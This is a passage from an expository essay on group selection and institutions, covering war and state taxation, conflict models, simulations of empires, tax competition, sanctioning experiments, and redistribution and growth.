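Zandee and colleagues ran two versions of the model with the same total amount of resource. In one, each patch had its own stock, while in the other, all agents drew on a single stock.

| | Each patch has its own stock | One stock for everyone |
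|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Population survived to step 1,000 in 98% of runs | Population died out in every run, on average at step 123 |
| Selection between groups | Favoured restraint in 96% of intervals | Opposed restraint in 71% of intervals |
| Selection within groups | Favoured restraint in 12% of intervals | Opposed restraint in 78% of intervals |

They used the Price equation to separate the two levels of selection. (The selection figures in the middle column cover the first half of the run, after which nearly all agents were restrained and little was left to select.)

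When resource stocks were local, unrestrained agents did better than restrained ones in their own group, but they ruined the land around them and died. Restrained agents who defended their land survived and slowly spread into the empty patches as the resource recovered. Group selection also favoured Ostrom's rules, and most agents ended up defending territory with their group, sharing only within it, and monitoring one another. In the process, the population's total mass peaked around step 25 and had fallen to 40% of that peak by step 100.

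Selection between groups favours restraint when each group has its own stock, but overuse when groups share one. Suppose a village leaves a tonne of fish in the water, and it grows into two tonnes. If the village has its own lake, it gains a tonne. If ten villages share the lake and catch equal amounts, the village gets back only 0.2 tonnes and loses 0.8, while the other nine gain 0.2 each. A village that holds back grows more slowly than its rivals. The faster-growing villages displace it, and then the fish run out for everyone. Wynne-Edwards similarly noted that if an animal population's food stays in one place, overeating harms only that population.

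Because all the groups depended on one stock, no group could escape the collapse and take over the empty land. Selection between groups can remove groups that destroy their own resource, but it can't stop groups from destroying a resource they all share.

The model leaves out a good deal. Its agents started in clusters of like-minded neighbours, which makes group selection easier, and Zandee and colleagues link the success of common property to this clustering. More importantly, the agents can't think ahead or negotiate. They copy whoever is currently biggest, and notice the damage to a global resource only when they run out of food. Zandee and colleagues write that global dilemmas don't have to end in collapse, and cite the protection of the ozone layer. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals responsible before any of them had lost much of its population or wealth to the damage.

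## War between states and the growth of taxation

Hayek thought it mattered little whether a group with better rules won by force or by example. The sociologist Charles Tilly gave force the leading part in the rise of one institution, the state that can tax its whole population. Gennaioli and Voth (2015), in *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, quote his best-known line, from 1990: "states made war, and war made states". Read as a case of group selection, the argument goes like this:

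1. European rulers fought almost constantly. A war between Great Powers was under way in 95% of the years from 1500 to 1700.
2. Wars became more expensive, so rulers who could raise taxes had an advantage.
3. Rulers who couldn't raise enough money lost territory, and some lost their whole state.
4. The winners handed their tax systems down to their successors and introduced them in the lands they conquered.

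Some of the history fits the idea that war between states promoted the growth of taxation. Poland's revenue was half of England's in 1500 and 5% of it in 1780, and Poland's neighbours had divided up the whole country by the end of the century. Prussia took Silesia from Austria in 1740, replaced the private contractors who collected taxes there with salaried officials, and more than doubled the revenue. The 42 main European peace settlements between 1500 and 1780 transferred about 20.6 million square kilometres of territory, including colonies.

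But conquest can't account for the whole rise in taxation. The economists Gennaioli and Voth measure "tax pressure" as a state's yearly revenue per person divided by the daily wage of an urban worker. Between 1500 and 1780, it rose from 1.5 to 15.5 in England and fell from 1.7 to 1.5 in the Ottoman Empire. If high-tax states had only replaced low-tax ones, the average could never have risen above the highest rate that already existed. England's own tax pressure rose tenfold, which the Price equation would count as change within a group. Tilly's argument covers such changes too, because a ruler who fears defeat may raise taxes before losing a war. But this foresight would work even if no state ever disappeared.

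### Why war didn't always build states

According to Gennaioli and Voth, frequent wars in medieval Europe, Bali and China's Warring States period did not produce strong central states. The Chinese case is doubtful, because the state of Qin came out of those wars with appointed officials, conscription and direct taxes, and absorbed all its rivals. Gennaioli and Voth think Europe was different after 1500 because winning wars came to depend on money. Cannon could knock down medieval walls in hours, so rulers built thick earthen fortifications at huge expense, and they also kept trained soldiers all year round. Military costs regularly made up 80% or more of government spending.

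In their model, two rulers each choose how much revenue, *R*, to raise. To raise more, a ruler has to take tax collection away from local lords, who resist. The cost is *cR*², where *c* is larger in countries with deeper internal divisions. Each ruler then collects the revenue twice. In peacetime the ruler enjoys it both times. If there is a war, the first round pays for the fighting, and the winner takes both countries' revenue in the second. With equally large armies, the home ruler wins with probability

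*R*ₕ^λ / (*R*ₕ^λ + *R*_f^λ)

where *R*_f is the foreign ruler's revenue and λ measures how much money matters. If one ruler has twice the other's revenue, the odds of winning are 2 to 1 when λ is 1, and 8 to 1 when λ is 3.

If the two countries are alike, one more unit of revenue is worth 2 to a ruler in peace, because the ruler collects it twice. In war, the first unit is spent on the fighting and the ruler keeps the second only half the time, which is worth 1/2. The extra unit also improves the chance of winning, which is worth λ/2. War therefore strengthens the case for building a tax system only if 1/2 + λ/2 exceeds 2, which requires λ > 3. If the chance of war is one half, rulers raise 25% less revenue than in a peaceful world when λ is 1, and 25% more when λ is 5.

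When money matters little to winning a war, revenue mostly makes a country a more attractive target. The poorer ruler then has more reason to attack, because they have little to lose and a fair chance of seizing a rich neighbour's taxes. When money matters a lot, the richer ruler attacks.

As money starts to decide wars, the ruler of a cohesive country invests in taxation, while the ruler of an internally divided one may find that the chance of winning is no longer worth a fight with the local lords. If the divided country also has the less effective army, its revenue can fall as money becomes more important. Gennaioli and Voth's proof that their original model has exactly one equilibrium covers only values of λ up to 1, and they used a simplified version to study higher values.

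### Battles and budgets in Europe

"State Capacity and Military Conflict" (Gennaioli and Voth, 2015) tests whether revenue helped states win wars, using 374 European battles fought between 1500 and 1800. Before 1650 the side with more revenue won less than half the time, and a larger lead in revenue didn't help. After 1650 the richer side won more often, and more so the larger its lead. Over the whole period, an increase of one standard deviation in the revenue gap raised the richer side's chance of victory from 54.5% to 62.8%. Population made no systematic difference.

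The evidence that money became more important in war around 1650 is weaker than it sounds. The main regressions could use only 257 of the battles, 38 of them from before 1650. The estimated effect of revenue is 0.45 for the early period and 0.62 for the later one. Gennaioli and Voth call the later estimate highly significant, but it is significant only at the 10% level. With so few early battles, the true effect could easily have been the same in both periods.

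They also looked for rulers who gave up. These are the chances that a state's tax pressure fell from one 50-year period to the next:

| | Cohesive states | Divided states |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1650 | 0% | 12.5% |
| After 1650 | 12.5% | 33% |

A state counts as divided if it scores high on a measure that combines its area, linguistic variety and the number of separate states on its territory in 1300. The pattern fits the model, but the regressions on tax pressure have only 53 observations, 19 of them from divided states, so one or two countries could change these percentages a good deal.

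Comparing states by how often their neighbours were at war is more informative, because Tilly's argument doesn't predict the result. Before 1650, states whose neighbours were often at war increased their taxes more slowly than average, whether they were cohesive or divided. After 1650, cohesive states with such neighbours increased their taxes slightly faster than average, while divided ones were still slower. Gennaioli and Voth say they are checking whether the correlations fit their theory, not measuring what war caused.

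Other researchers have also concluded that war builds states only under certain conditions. *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* lists several from earlier work: the state is already fairly capable, the land is populated densely enough to be worth defending, or the people are united enough to pool their resources. Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa in the 19th and 20th centuries are the standard examples of rivalry without much taxation. Similarly, Galor (2026) argues in *Cultural Adaptation and the Uneven Emergence of Large-Scale Cooperation* that conflict expanded cooperation only in societies where older ecological pressures had already begun to encourage it.

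Selection by war therefore seems to amplify existing differences. It helps explain why the gap between strong and weak European states widened after 1650, but it does much less to explain how some of them became cohesive.

### What war selects for

If conquest spreads the institutions of the strongest societies, *Anti-Malthus* (Levine and Modica, 2013) helps to show whether those institutions would be good to live under. In its model, conflict favours societies with the most "free resources", meaning the output left after subtracting what people need to live on, the payments needed to make them work, transfers, and whatever the elite consumes.

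The model divides the world into many equal plots of land. On each plot, people settle into rules that nobody gains by breaking alone, often because the others shun rule-breakers. Plots can join into societies, which disrupt one another's plots. More powerful societies are better at disrupting others and resisting disruption. A disrupted plot goes through turmoil and then settles into new rules, which may differ from the attacker's. But a plot that stays outside a strong neighbour's society is likely to be disrupted again, so it eventually joins.

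Levine and Modica proved that if there are many plots of land and random upsets are rare, a single society occupies all the land nearly all the time. Among societies that try to expand, this society has the most power per plot, measured at its weakest plot. A stronger society that doesn't try to expand won't last, because it never tries to win back the land it loses.

The title refers to Thomas Malthus, who argued that population tends to grow until people are close to starving. Suppose *z* people on a plot produce 100√*z* units of food, and each needs 5 to survive:

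| People | Output | Output per person | Free resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 500 | 20 | 375 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 500 |
| 400 | 2,000 | 5 | 0 |

People are best off in the smallest society, but the society of 100 would conquer both it and the society of 400, whose members have no time to spare from farming to fight. So war leaves people above the subsistence level that Malthus feared, but below their maximum welfare. If a better technology doubled output at every size, the winning society in this example would have 400 people, still with 10 units each. With other production functions, the amount per person can rise or fall.

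Free resources help a society win wars only if it spends them on war. In Levine and Modica's comparison, a society that turns its surplus into swords defeats one that turns it into jewellery, although people enjoy jewellery and not swords.

Levine and Modica also show that conflict can favour coercion. Suppose effort costs a worker 1 unit and raises the chance of a harvest worth 1.5 from 25% to 75%. Effort then adds only 0.75 on average, so everyone would be better off if workers rested. But if rulers can punish anyone without a harvest by the equivalent of 2 units, people will work for no pay. Free resources per worker rise from 0.375 to 1.125. They call this a kind of slavery.

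When rulers can't punish a lack of effort, as may be true with inventors whose effort nobody can observe, they have to pay 2 units for each success. Discoveries worth between 2 and 3 units would be worth the effort, but the payments would exceed the gain. A society that maximises free resources therefore doesn't make these discoveries.

### Why a war tax isn't a sharing rule

Sharing among foragers and taxes for armies both take part of what people earn, but only sharing reduces the relative differences between them. Suppose two members of a society earn 90 and 110, so the richer one has 22% more, and the tax rate is 50%. If the society divides the proceeds equally, they end up with 95 and 105, and the richer one has only about 11% more. If it spends the proceeds on an army, they end up with 45 and 55, and the richer one still has 22% more. A tax spent this way therefore doesn't reduce the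 relative disadvantage of cooperators who fall behind.

In Levine and Modica's accounting, transfers even count against a society. If the society of 100 people gave 200 of its 500 spare units to its poorest members, it would have 300 left for war, and the society of 25 people would have more free resources per plot. Conflict can still favour sharing that increases output by more than it uses up. Levine and Modica mention that British workers in the 19th century ate roast beef and were stronger for it than workers on the continent, and they presume it also made them better soldiers. Selection by war would eliminate sharing that only improved people's lives.

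Levine and Modica acknowledge that their theory reduces a society's strength to one number and ignores geography, though seas and mountains have protected many weaker societies. The theory also assumes that institutions spread through conflict and not through people moving to better places, although they accept that such movement happens and favours efficiency over free resources. The theorem describes the very long run and gives no dates. The New Guinea records suggest that conquest spreads customs slowly even among small groups.

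Conflict may also make power less equal. Makowsky and Smaldino, in *The Evolution of Power and the Divergence of Cooperative Norms*, simulated groups whose institutions determine how much influence each member has over dealings with other groups. If groups don't interact directly, those with the most cooperative members do best. But as raids and wars become more frequent, selection increasingly favours groups in which richer members have more influence. Most members of these groups cooperate and so produce plenty of resources, while the selfish members become richer and lead. These mostly altruistic groups with selfish leaders can beat both altruistic and selfish groups.

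In Bowles's simulations, by contrast, conflict between bands helped food sharing to spread. Both results come from models of war between groups, but the models differ in whether groups can change their sharing rules or their distribution of power. Competition between groups therefore does not by itself favour equality.

### A simulation of Old World empires

Peter Turchin, who came to history from ecology, has tried to test the role of war against the historical record. Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013), in *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies*, simulated Africa, Europe and Asia from 1500 BC to AD 1500 on a grid of squares 100 kilometres wide. Each farming square starts as an independent state. The model concerns "ultrasocial" traits, meaning norms and institutions that hold very large societies together, such as professional bureaucracies. It works as follows:

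1. Communities lose ultrasocial traits much more easily than they gain them, because the traits are costly. If losing one were 99 times as likely as gaining one, only 1% of communities would have it in the absence of war.
2. States attack their neighbours. A state's power rises with its size multiplied by its average number of ultrasocial traits, and mountains help defenders. An attacker with power 30 beats a defender with power 10 half of the time, and a weaker attacker always fails.
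3. The winner annexes the square. The losing community may also take on the winner's traits, whether ultrasocial or not.
4. Military technologies, such as chariots and cavalry, start next to the Eurasian steppe and spread outwards. They make it more likely that losers take on the winners' traits.
5. Any state can fall apart. Large states are more likely to do so, and states with many ultrasocial traits less likely.

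The researchers then mapped every historical state larger than about 100,000 square kilometres, century by century, and counted how often each square belonged to one in each of the three millennia. They calculated R², the share of the variation in these counts that the simulation accounts for:

| Version of the model | R² |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.65 |
| Mountains have no effect | 0.48 |
| Military technology starts in random places | 0.17 |
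| Military technology has no effect | 0.16 |

The simulated empires first appear in Mesopotamia, Egypt and northern China, as the real ones did. The fit was about 0.5 or better over a broad range of settings, so the fit of 0.65 didn't depend on one particular choice.

This is an impressive result for a model with 12 parameters, but it supports a narrower claim than "war created the state". The 7,941 data points in the comparison are far from independent, because one empire of 3 million square kilometres fills 300 squares. The weaker versions are the same model with parts switched off, so the test doesn't compare war with rival explanations such as trade or irrigation. The historical maps show only how large states were, and nobody measured whether the larger ones had more ultrasocial traits, let alone higher taxes.

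Currie, Turchin and colleagues (2020), in *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe*, later found that how long an area had been farmed also predicted where large societies arose. Peter Richerson, commenting on Turchin's blog post *Can math explain history*, suggested that peacemakers contribute as much as warriors because they devise institutions, such as world religions, that bring peace to a larger area, and Turchin agreed. On this view, war determines which institutions survive, but people invent them for other reasons.

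### Comparing war with other causes

Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) tested rival explanations in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, using Seshat, a databank of past societies. They compared more than 100,000 combinations of 17 variables representing the main theories of why societies became larger and more complex. The best-supported combination was rising farm productivity and new military technology, above all iron weapons and cavalry in the first millennium BC.

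Farming matters here for the reason Levine and Modica's model suggests, which is that people need a surplus before anyone can tax it. The military half of the finding is harder to interpret. According to *Blossoms through time*, Complexity Science Hub's visualisation of the results, the variety and sophistication of a society's weapons stand in for the intensity of its conflicts. But a large, rich state can afford more kinds of weapon even if it fights no more than others, so the measure may partly reflect the complexity it is supposed to explain.

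The databank covers over 400 societies, but they come from only 30 sampling locations, and for many of them historians don't know whether some institution existed. How researchers fill such gaps can decide the result. In 2021 *Nature* published the retraction of a 2019 paper, also based on Seshat, about whether complex societies came before belief in moralising gods. Critics had shown that its conclusion depended on treating missing records as evidence that the belief was absent.

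The many studies that use the Seshat databank do not independently confirm one another, because they share the same data. A 2026 review, *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, found eight quantitative studies of social complexity, six of which used Seshat. *The two types of society* reanalysed 51 Seshat variables with a different statistical method and largely reproduced earlier findings, but those findings concerned how societies cluster into types, not how war affects them.

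Societies also became simpler at times. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* reports that complexity has increased more often than it has decreased, and that many societies shrank because they never developed the institutions needed to control a larger area. We would expect this if selection acted on institutions that are hard to invent and easy to lose.

### Mass armies and taxes on the rich

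A state that can tax may still tax mainly the poor. The taxes Britain had centralised by 1780 were customs and excise duties, which people paid when they bought goods. For *Taxing the Rich* (2016), the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied 20 countries over two centuries and found that the large increases in taxes on the wealthy came with the mass mobilisation of the two world wars. In the United States, the top rate of income tax rose from 7% in 1913 to 77% in 1918.

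They argue that when a government conscripts millions of ordinary people while the rich stay at home or profit from the war, people see this as unfair and demand that it conscript wealth as well. Neither universal suffrage nor rising inequality had the same effect by itself. As armies came to rely more on technology than on large numbers of soldiers, the fairness argument became less persuasive and top tax rates fell.

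If they are right, the type of war matters more than the amount of competition between states. Eighteenth-century rulers fought constantly with professional armies and had little reason to tax the rich for the sake of fairness. The mechanism can also work without any state losing a war. Voters and politicians changed the tax within a few years, far faster than conquest could have spread it. Selection might still play a part if states that taxed the rich could mobilise more soldiers and so won more wars, but this would require evidence that such taxes affected who won.

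### Tax capacity without rival states

Tax capacity could also grow in a country that faces no external threat. Muñoz-Sobrado (2025), in *Universalization and the Origins of Fiscal Capacity*, built a model with one country, an elite that sets taxes, and citizens who decide how much of their income to report. Citizens give some weight, κ, to the question of what would happen if everybody did as they do. With income set at 1, each reports

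1 − (*t*/*c*)(1 − κφ)

where *t* is the tax rate, *c* is now the strictness of enforcement, and φ is what a unit of revenue is worth to citizens, given how the elite spends it.

With a tax rate of 40% and *c* = 1, selfish citizens (κ = 0) report 60% of their income, so the state collects 24% of all income. If κ is 0.3 and the elite spends everything on public goods worth 1.5 per unit, citizens report 78% and the state collects about 31%. If the elite keeps most of the money, φ falls and so does revenue. A selfish elite may therefore provide public goods because citizens will then pay more tax.

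In a second version, only the elite knows how valuable public spending is. When the elite spends on public goods, citizens infer that these goods are valuable and immediately report more income, so one reform can lift a country out of low taxes and poor services. Muñoz-Sobrado's examples are the Nordic countries, where people pay their taxes although enforcement is only moderate, and Botswana after the discovery of diamonds.

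The model shows that tax capacity can grow without war. It doesn't show how often this happened, and it takes citizens' moral attitudes largely as given. Those attitudes might have evolved. The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull, who devised this type of preference, showed in 2013 that evolution can favour it under assortment, when people tend to interact with others like themselves. Assortment among citizens doesn't require conquest, so a country's high taxes and good services aren't enough to show that its ancestors defeated neighbours who lacked them.

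## Taxes and redistribution when people and money can move

A country that taxes heavily can lose people and money to its neighbours even in peacetime. When residents and investors can leave, governments compete for them constantly, and this competition can change rules within a few years. The rules it favours depend on who can leave and what they want.

### Choosing a town

Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, argued that people reveal what they want from local government when they choose where to live. A family with children may pick a town that spends a lot on schools, while another household picks one with a municipal golf course. The more towns there are, and the more they differ, the closer each household can get to the package it prefers. Tiebout was replying to leading economists of the 1950s, who thought that no market could show a government how much people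 wanted public goods. They reasoned that people would understate their wish for a park, for example, because admitting it might raise their taxes and they could enjoy the park anyway.

His model needs strong assumptions. There are many towns, and people know what each one charges and provides. They can move freely and live on dividends, so nobody has to stay near a job. Each town also has an ideal size, because some resource there is in fixed supply. Suppose a town has 600 yards of beach and its 13,000 residents want 500. If the population doubled, they would want 1,000 yards and be 400 short. Towns below their ideal size recruit newcomers, and full ones keep them out with zoning laws.

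This kind of competition sorts people between towns and doesn't have to produce a single winning rule. A town with high taxes and good schools can exist beside one with low taxes and poor schools, as long as each suits enough people. Waste is harder to sustain because anyone can compare the costs of similar towns, and Tiebout expected a town manager whose costs were high to lose the job.

He accepted that people know less and move less than his model assumes. He also saw a problem with services that benefit other towns. When a town sprays its trees against Dutch elm disease, it protects its neighbours' trees too, so people can benefit without moving there. He thought the argument was weaker for American states than for towns. It must be weaker still for countries, since languages and immigration laws make moving harder.

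### A group with sanctions and a group without

In Tiebout's towns nobody can refuse to pay. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published an experiment in 2006 in which newcomers could, and Gürerk (2007), in *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas*, gives the details. The 84 participants played in sets of 12 for 30 rounds, which went like this:

1. Each person chose between a group with sanctions and a group without.
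2. Each received 20 units of money and decided how much to put into their group's common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members.
3. Each received another 20 units. In the group with sanctions, a member could spend a unit to take 3 from someone else or to give someone else 1.

| | First round | Last round | Average of all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
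| Share choosing the group with sanctions | 36.9% | 92.9% | |
| Contribution with sanctions (out of 20) | 12.7 | 19.4 | 18.3 |
| Contribution without sanctions (out of 20) | 7.3 | 0 | 2.9 |

At first, free riders earned more in the group without sanctions, an average of 49.7 compared with 30.2 in the group with them. But contributions in the group without sanctions collapsed, and from the fifth round onwards, high contributors in the group with sanctions earned more than free riders in the other group. People then moved to the group with sanctions. Four-fifths of those who moved raised their contribution at once, and 27% went from giving nothing to giving everything.

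This depended on the 13% of participants who, in the first round, joined the group with sanctions, contributed at least 15 units and paid to punish people who gave little. Later, 63% of newcomers started punishing as soon as they arrived. By the end, high contributors who punished earned under 2% less than those who didn't, because they rarely had anyone left to punish. In a follow-up, a group that could only punish did as well as one that could both punish and reward, while a group that could only reward did poorly.

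The result has held up fairly well. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment exactly with 1,008 people in seven European cities (*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*). They give the original's last-round contribution without sanctions as 3.2, not 0. Results in five cities met all the criteria the researchers had set in advance. In Oxford only 64% of people ended up in the group with sanctions, and in Oxford and Warsaw its members didn't earn significantly more than others. People were also less wary of sanctions at the start than in 2006, with between 53% and 69% choosing them in the first round.

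The experiment shows that a group can take in free riders and turn most of them into contributors, which is one way for a cooperative norm to spread without conquest. But all the participants had the same income. The sanctions made people pay for something that benefited them all, and nobody had to give money to poorer members.

### When the rich can leave

Redistribution is harder to sustain if people can move, because some members lose by it permanently. Tiebout left redistribution out and treated the fair distribution of income as a separate question. Suppose a town follows the sharing rule from Bowles's models, taking 25% of every income and dividing the money equally. Residents who earn more than the average lose 25% of the difference, and those who earn less gain 25% of it. Five residents earn 160, 130, 100, 70 and 40, so the average is 100. A neighbouring town shares nothing, and moving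 there costs 10.

1. The person earning 160 loses 15 by staying, so they leave. The average falls to 85.
2. The person earning 130 used to lose 7.5 but now loses 11.25, so they leave too. The average falls to 70.
3. The person earning 100 loses 7.5 and stays.

The poorest resident gained 15 from sharing at the start and now gains 7.5. With a tax of 16%, nobody would have left and the poorest would have gained 9.6. The threat of people leaving therefore limits how much a town can share, and a town that exceeds the limit can end up helping its poor less. Poor people elsewhere have an incentive to move in, which would lower the average further.

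Foragers can leave their bands, yet many share most of their food, partly as insurance against bad luck. Such sharing can survive when members are free to leave because nearly all of them expect to need it. When people know they will always be rich or always be poor, sharing between them depends much more on how hard it is to leave.

### When capital can leave

Money is usually easier to move than a household. Zodrow and Mieszkowski (1986), in *Pigou, Tiebout, Property Taxation, and the Underprovision of Local Public Goods*, modeled what happens when governments tax capital that can go elsewhere. Their model has many identical places, each with a fixed amount of land. The total amount of capital is also fixed, but its owners can invest it anywhere, so the after-tax return is the same everywhere.

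Two identical countries, A and B, illustrate the logic. Each starts with 100 units of capital, and its residents own its land and half of the two countries' combined capital. If one country's tax on capital is one percentage point higher than the other's, 5 units of capital move to the other country. Tax revenue pays for public services. One more unit of services is worth 1 unit of private income to residents when they have 6 units of services, and 1.25 when they have 4.

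| | A's capital | B's capital | A's services | B's services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both tax at 6% | 100 | 100 | 6 | 6 |
| A cuts its tax to 5% | 105 | 95 | 5.25 | 5.7 |
| Both tax at 4% | 100 | 100 | 4 | 4 |

The best outcome for both countries is a tax of 6%. But if A cuts its tax to 5%, its residents lose services worth about 0.8 and gain about 1.0 in private income. Half of that gain comes from the land, which earns more when more capital is used on it, and half from a higher after-tax return on their investments. A's residents end up about 0.2 better off, while B's are about 0.3 worse off. B then has a reason to cut its own tax.

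The cuts stop at 4%, when each country again has 100 units of capital. Residents of each country have gained 2 units of private income but lost 2 units of services that were worth 2.25 to them. Each country is therefore worse off by 0.25, but neither would gain by raising its tax alone.

In Zodrow and Mieszkowski's general formula, each government stops raising the tax when one more unit of services is worth

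1/(1 − *Tφ*/*K*)

units of private income. *T* is the tax rate, *K* is the capital in the country, and *φ* is how much capital leaves when the rate rises by one point. In the example, 1/(1 − 4 × 5/100) is 1.25. If capital couldn't leave, *φ* would be 0 and governments would provide services until the last unit was worth exactly what it cost. With very many countries instead of two, *φ* would be 10 in this example, and the tax would fall to about 2.8%.

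The two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, like the groups in Ispolatov's model that benefit their neighbours at their own expense. Competition between the countries therefore doesn't favour the rule that is best for everybody.

The conclusion assumes that governments want what their residents want. If officials waste part of the revenue, residents may benefit when the government loses some of it. Zodrow and Mieszkowski also point out that the opposite problem can arise when people move instead of capital. If each new resident lowers the cost of services per head, towns that compete for residents may provide too many services.

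### Why land is different

Landowners can't move their land to a country with lower taxes. Suppose both countries in the example charge their landowners a fixed total of 2 units a year. The charge drives no capital away, and it lets the governments rely less on taxing capital. The tax on capital settles at about 2.7% instead of 4%, but services rise from 4 units to about 4.7. Zodrow and Mieszkowski prove the same point in general with a fixed charge per resident, which people in their model can't avoid because they don't move.

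Other tax bases are somewhere in between. Oil stays where it is, and most people shop near home. Workers with family and friends nearby rarely emigrate over a few points of tax. When capital leaves, land and workers become less productive, so landowners and workers often pay part of a tax on capital. The taxes that are easiest to keep are often not the ones that redistribute most. *Public Finance, Economic Growth and Inequality*, an OECD survey, reports that income taxes harm growth more than taxes on consumption and property do, but that shifting from income to consumption taxes usually makes a tax system less progressive.

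Property taxes combine a tax on land with a tax on buildings, and investors can put up their next building elsewhere. Economists disagree about how much this matters. Fischel (2000), in *Municipal Corporations, Homeowners, and the Benefit View of the Property Tax*, argues that in towns with zoning, the tax works like a fee for local services and is efficient. Zodrow and Mieszkowski doubt that zoning is precise enough to make the tax work this way. Calabrese, Epple and Romano (2011), in *Inefficiencies from Metropolitan Political and Fiscal Decentralization*, found large losses from financing local services with property taxes in a model fitted to realistic values.

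### Corporate taxes and the global minimum

Competition has pushed down tax rates on company profits, much as the capital model predicts. The average official rate across countries was about 40% in 1980 and about 24% in the mid-2020s. The United States cut its federal rate from 46% to 21% over that period. But the average has changed little in recent years, and in rich countries the revenue from these taxes hasn't fallen as a share of national income. Profits have grown, and many governments removed exemptions when they cut their rates.

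In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed to limit this competition. They agreed that multinational groups with yearly revenue of at least 750 million euros should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in every country where they operate. If a group earns 100 in a country that taxes it at 5%, the country where its parent company is based can collect the remaining 10. The low rate then saves the group nothing, so the low-tax country has a reason to collect the 10 itself.

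This enforcement pays for itself, unlike punishment in Gürerk's experiment, because the enforcing country keeps the money. A minimum rate can also be useful without being the ideal rate. In the two-country example, a minimum of 5% would recover three-quarters of what both countries lose by competing down to 4%.

Many countries, including most of the European Union, began applying the rules in 2024. The United States rejected them in January 2025. In January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the top-up taxes that other countries charge on profits earned abroad. These groups are still subject to the United States' own minimum tax on foreign profits, and to any minimum tax a country charges on profits earned within its borders. The exemption gives multinationals a reason to prefer an American parent company. The 15% minimum also exempts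 some of the profit of companies with staff and buildings in a country, so governments can still compete for factories.

### Does redistribution slow growth?

Redistribution could also put a society at a disadvantage by slowing economic growth, even if nobody moved. The economist Arthur Okun called this the "big tradeoff" in 1975. In *Redistribution, Inequality, and Growth*, Ostry, Berg and Tsangarides (2014) found little evidence of it in data on many countries, except in extreme cases. Average amounts of redistribution were associated with faster and longer-lasting growth, apparently because they lowered inequality. Very large redistributions may have directly shortened spells of growth, but Ostry and colleagues thought the benefit of lower inequality roughly cancelled this out.

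Studies of this kind usually measure redistribution by how much taxes and benefits reduce inequality, which combines pensions with help for the poor. Christl, De Poli and Köppl-Turyna (2025), in *Does redistribution hurt growth?*, separated the two kinds of spending in 25 EU countries between 2007 and 2019. According to their 2024 working paper, redistribution to people with low incomes raised growth in the short run by increasing consumption and private investment, while redistribution to people with higher incomes lowered growth. They also found that inequality before taxes raised short-run growth. The period includes a deep recession, when extra spending by poor households probably helped growth more than usual.

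*Redistribution, Local Spending, and Growth*, by Hansen and Jensen, provides better evidence about causes. After a 1937 reform, Denmark began reimbursing municipalities for some social, medical and school spending. The grants led municipalities to spend more and reduced inequality, without lowering average income or the profitability of firms. But the money came from a national scheme, so the study doesn't show what happens when a municipality has to pay for redistribution by taxing people who can leave.

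However, *The effect of the size and the mix of public spending*, a study of OECD countries, found that public investment and education raised long-run growth, while pensions and subsidies lowered it. It also found that governments could become too large for growth unless they were very effective.

Moderate redistribution probably does little harm to growth, and how a government redistributes seems to matter more than how much. Comparisons between countries can't rule out a small effect, because growth rates vary so much by chance, but it would take many centuries for a small effect to let one society displace another.

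### An unequal leader and more equal followers

Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2017), in *Asymmetric Growth and Institutions in an Interdependent World*, give a reason why equal and unequal countries might grow at the same rate forever. In their model, countries borrow technology from one another:

1. Entrepreneurs invent more if they work hard, but nobody can observe their effort. They work hard only if success pays much better than failure.
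2. Each country chooses between "cutthroat" rewards, which are unequal enough to make entrepreneurs work hard, and "cuddly" rewards, which give all of them the same income.
3. A country's technology grows at a rate of *g* × (*N*/*N*ⱼ)^φ, where *N*ⱼ is its own technology and *N* is the best in the world. Countries that are further behind have more to borrow and grow faster. The exponent φ measures how much borrowing helps.
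4. *g* is higher in a cutthroat country than in a cuddly one.

Acemoglu and colleagues chose values to match data from rich countries. With these values, *g* is 2.1% a year under cutthroat rewards and about 1.7% under cuddly rewards, and φ is 0.51. If two countries start equal and only one is cutthroat, the cuddly country at first grows by about 1.7% a year and falls behind. As the gap widens, it has more technology to borrow from the leader, so its growth speeds up until it also reaches 2.1%. Its income is then about 68% of the leader's and stays at that ratio.

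If a follower became cutthroat, it would eventually catch up with the leader, but its long-run growth rate would still be 2.1%, so many followers would rather be somewhat poorer and more secure. If the leader became cuddly when all the followers were, growth would fall to 1.7% everywhere, including in the leader. The leader therefore stays cutthroat, even though its citizens are worse off than people in a follower country that isn't too far behind. Innovation here resembles weak altruism, in which the giver's own share of the benefit is larger than what it gives up.

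Domestic politics can decide which country leads in innovation. Suppose two countries start out alike, but one has a strong social democratic party that blocks very unequal rewards. The other country then has to provide the innovation, and the first gets both equality and growth. Acemoglu and colleagues quote Hayek's earlier, harsher version of this point, that the progress of an egalitarian society would be "essentially parasitical" because others would have paid for the knowledge it used.

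The inequality that matters in the model is between successful and unsuccessful entrepreneurs. Acemoglu and colleagues stress that this inequality doesn't require a weak safety net for the poor, so the model is no reason for the United States to do without a safety net.

Their main evidence is a case study of the drug industry. American patients pay more for the same medicines than patients in other rich countries, where governments control prices. New drugs also reach the American market earlier. In 2006, American drug companies spent 21.8% of their sales on research, compared with 10.4% in Germany and 11.1% in Sweden. But British companies spent 23.1%, although Britain controls prices too. Acemoglu and colleagues admit that these figures vary a lot from year to year. European companies also sell in America, so high American prices reward their research too.

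Critics had attacked the evidence in the 2012 version of the paper, which compared countries by income per person and by patents filed in the United States. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* quotes the writer Matt Bruenig, who argued that the patent figures mostly showed that America had more "patent trolls", firms that make money by suing over patents. *Are the Nordic Countries Really Less Innovative Than the US?*, by Maliranta, Määttänen and Vihriälä, counted only inventions with patents in the United States, Europe and Japan. In 2008 there were 49 of these per million people in the United States, 88 in Sweden, 64 in Finland and 61 in Denmark. Sweden and Finland also spent a larger share of national income on business research than the United States did. Outside electronics and telecommunications, Finnish manufacturing workers produced more per hour than American ones.

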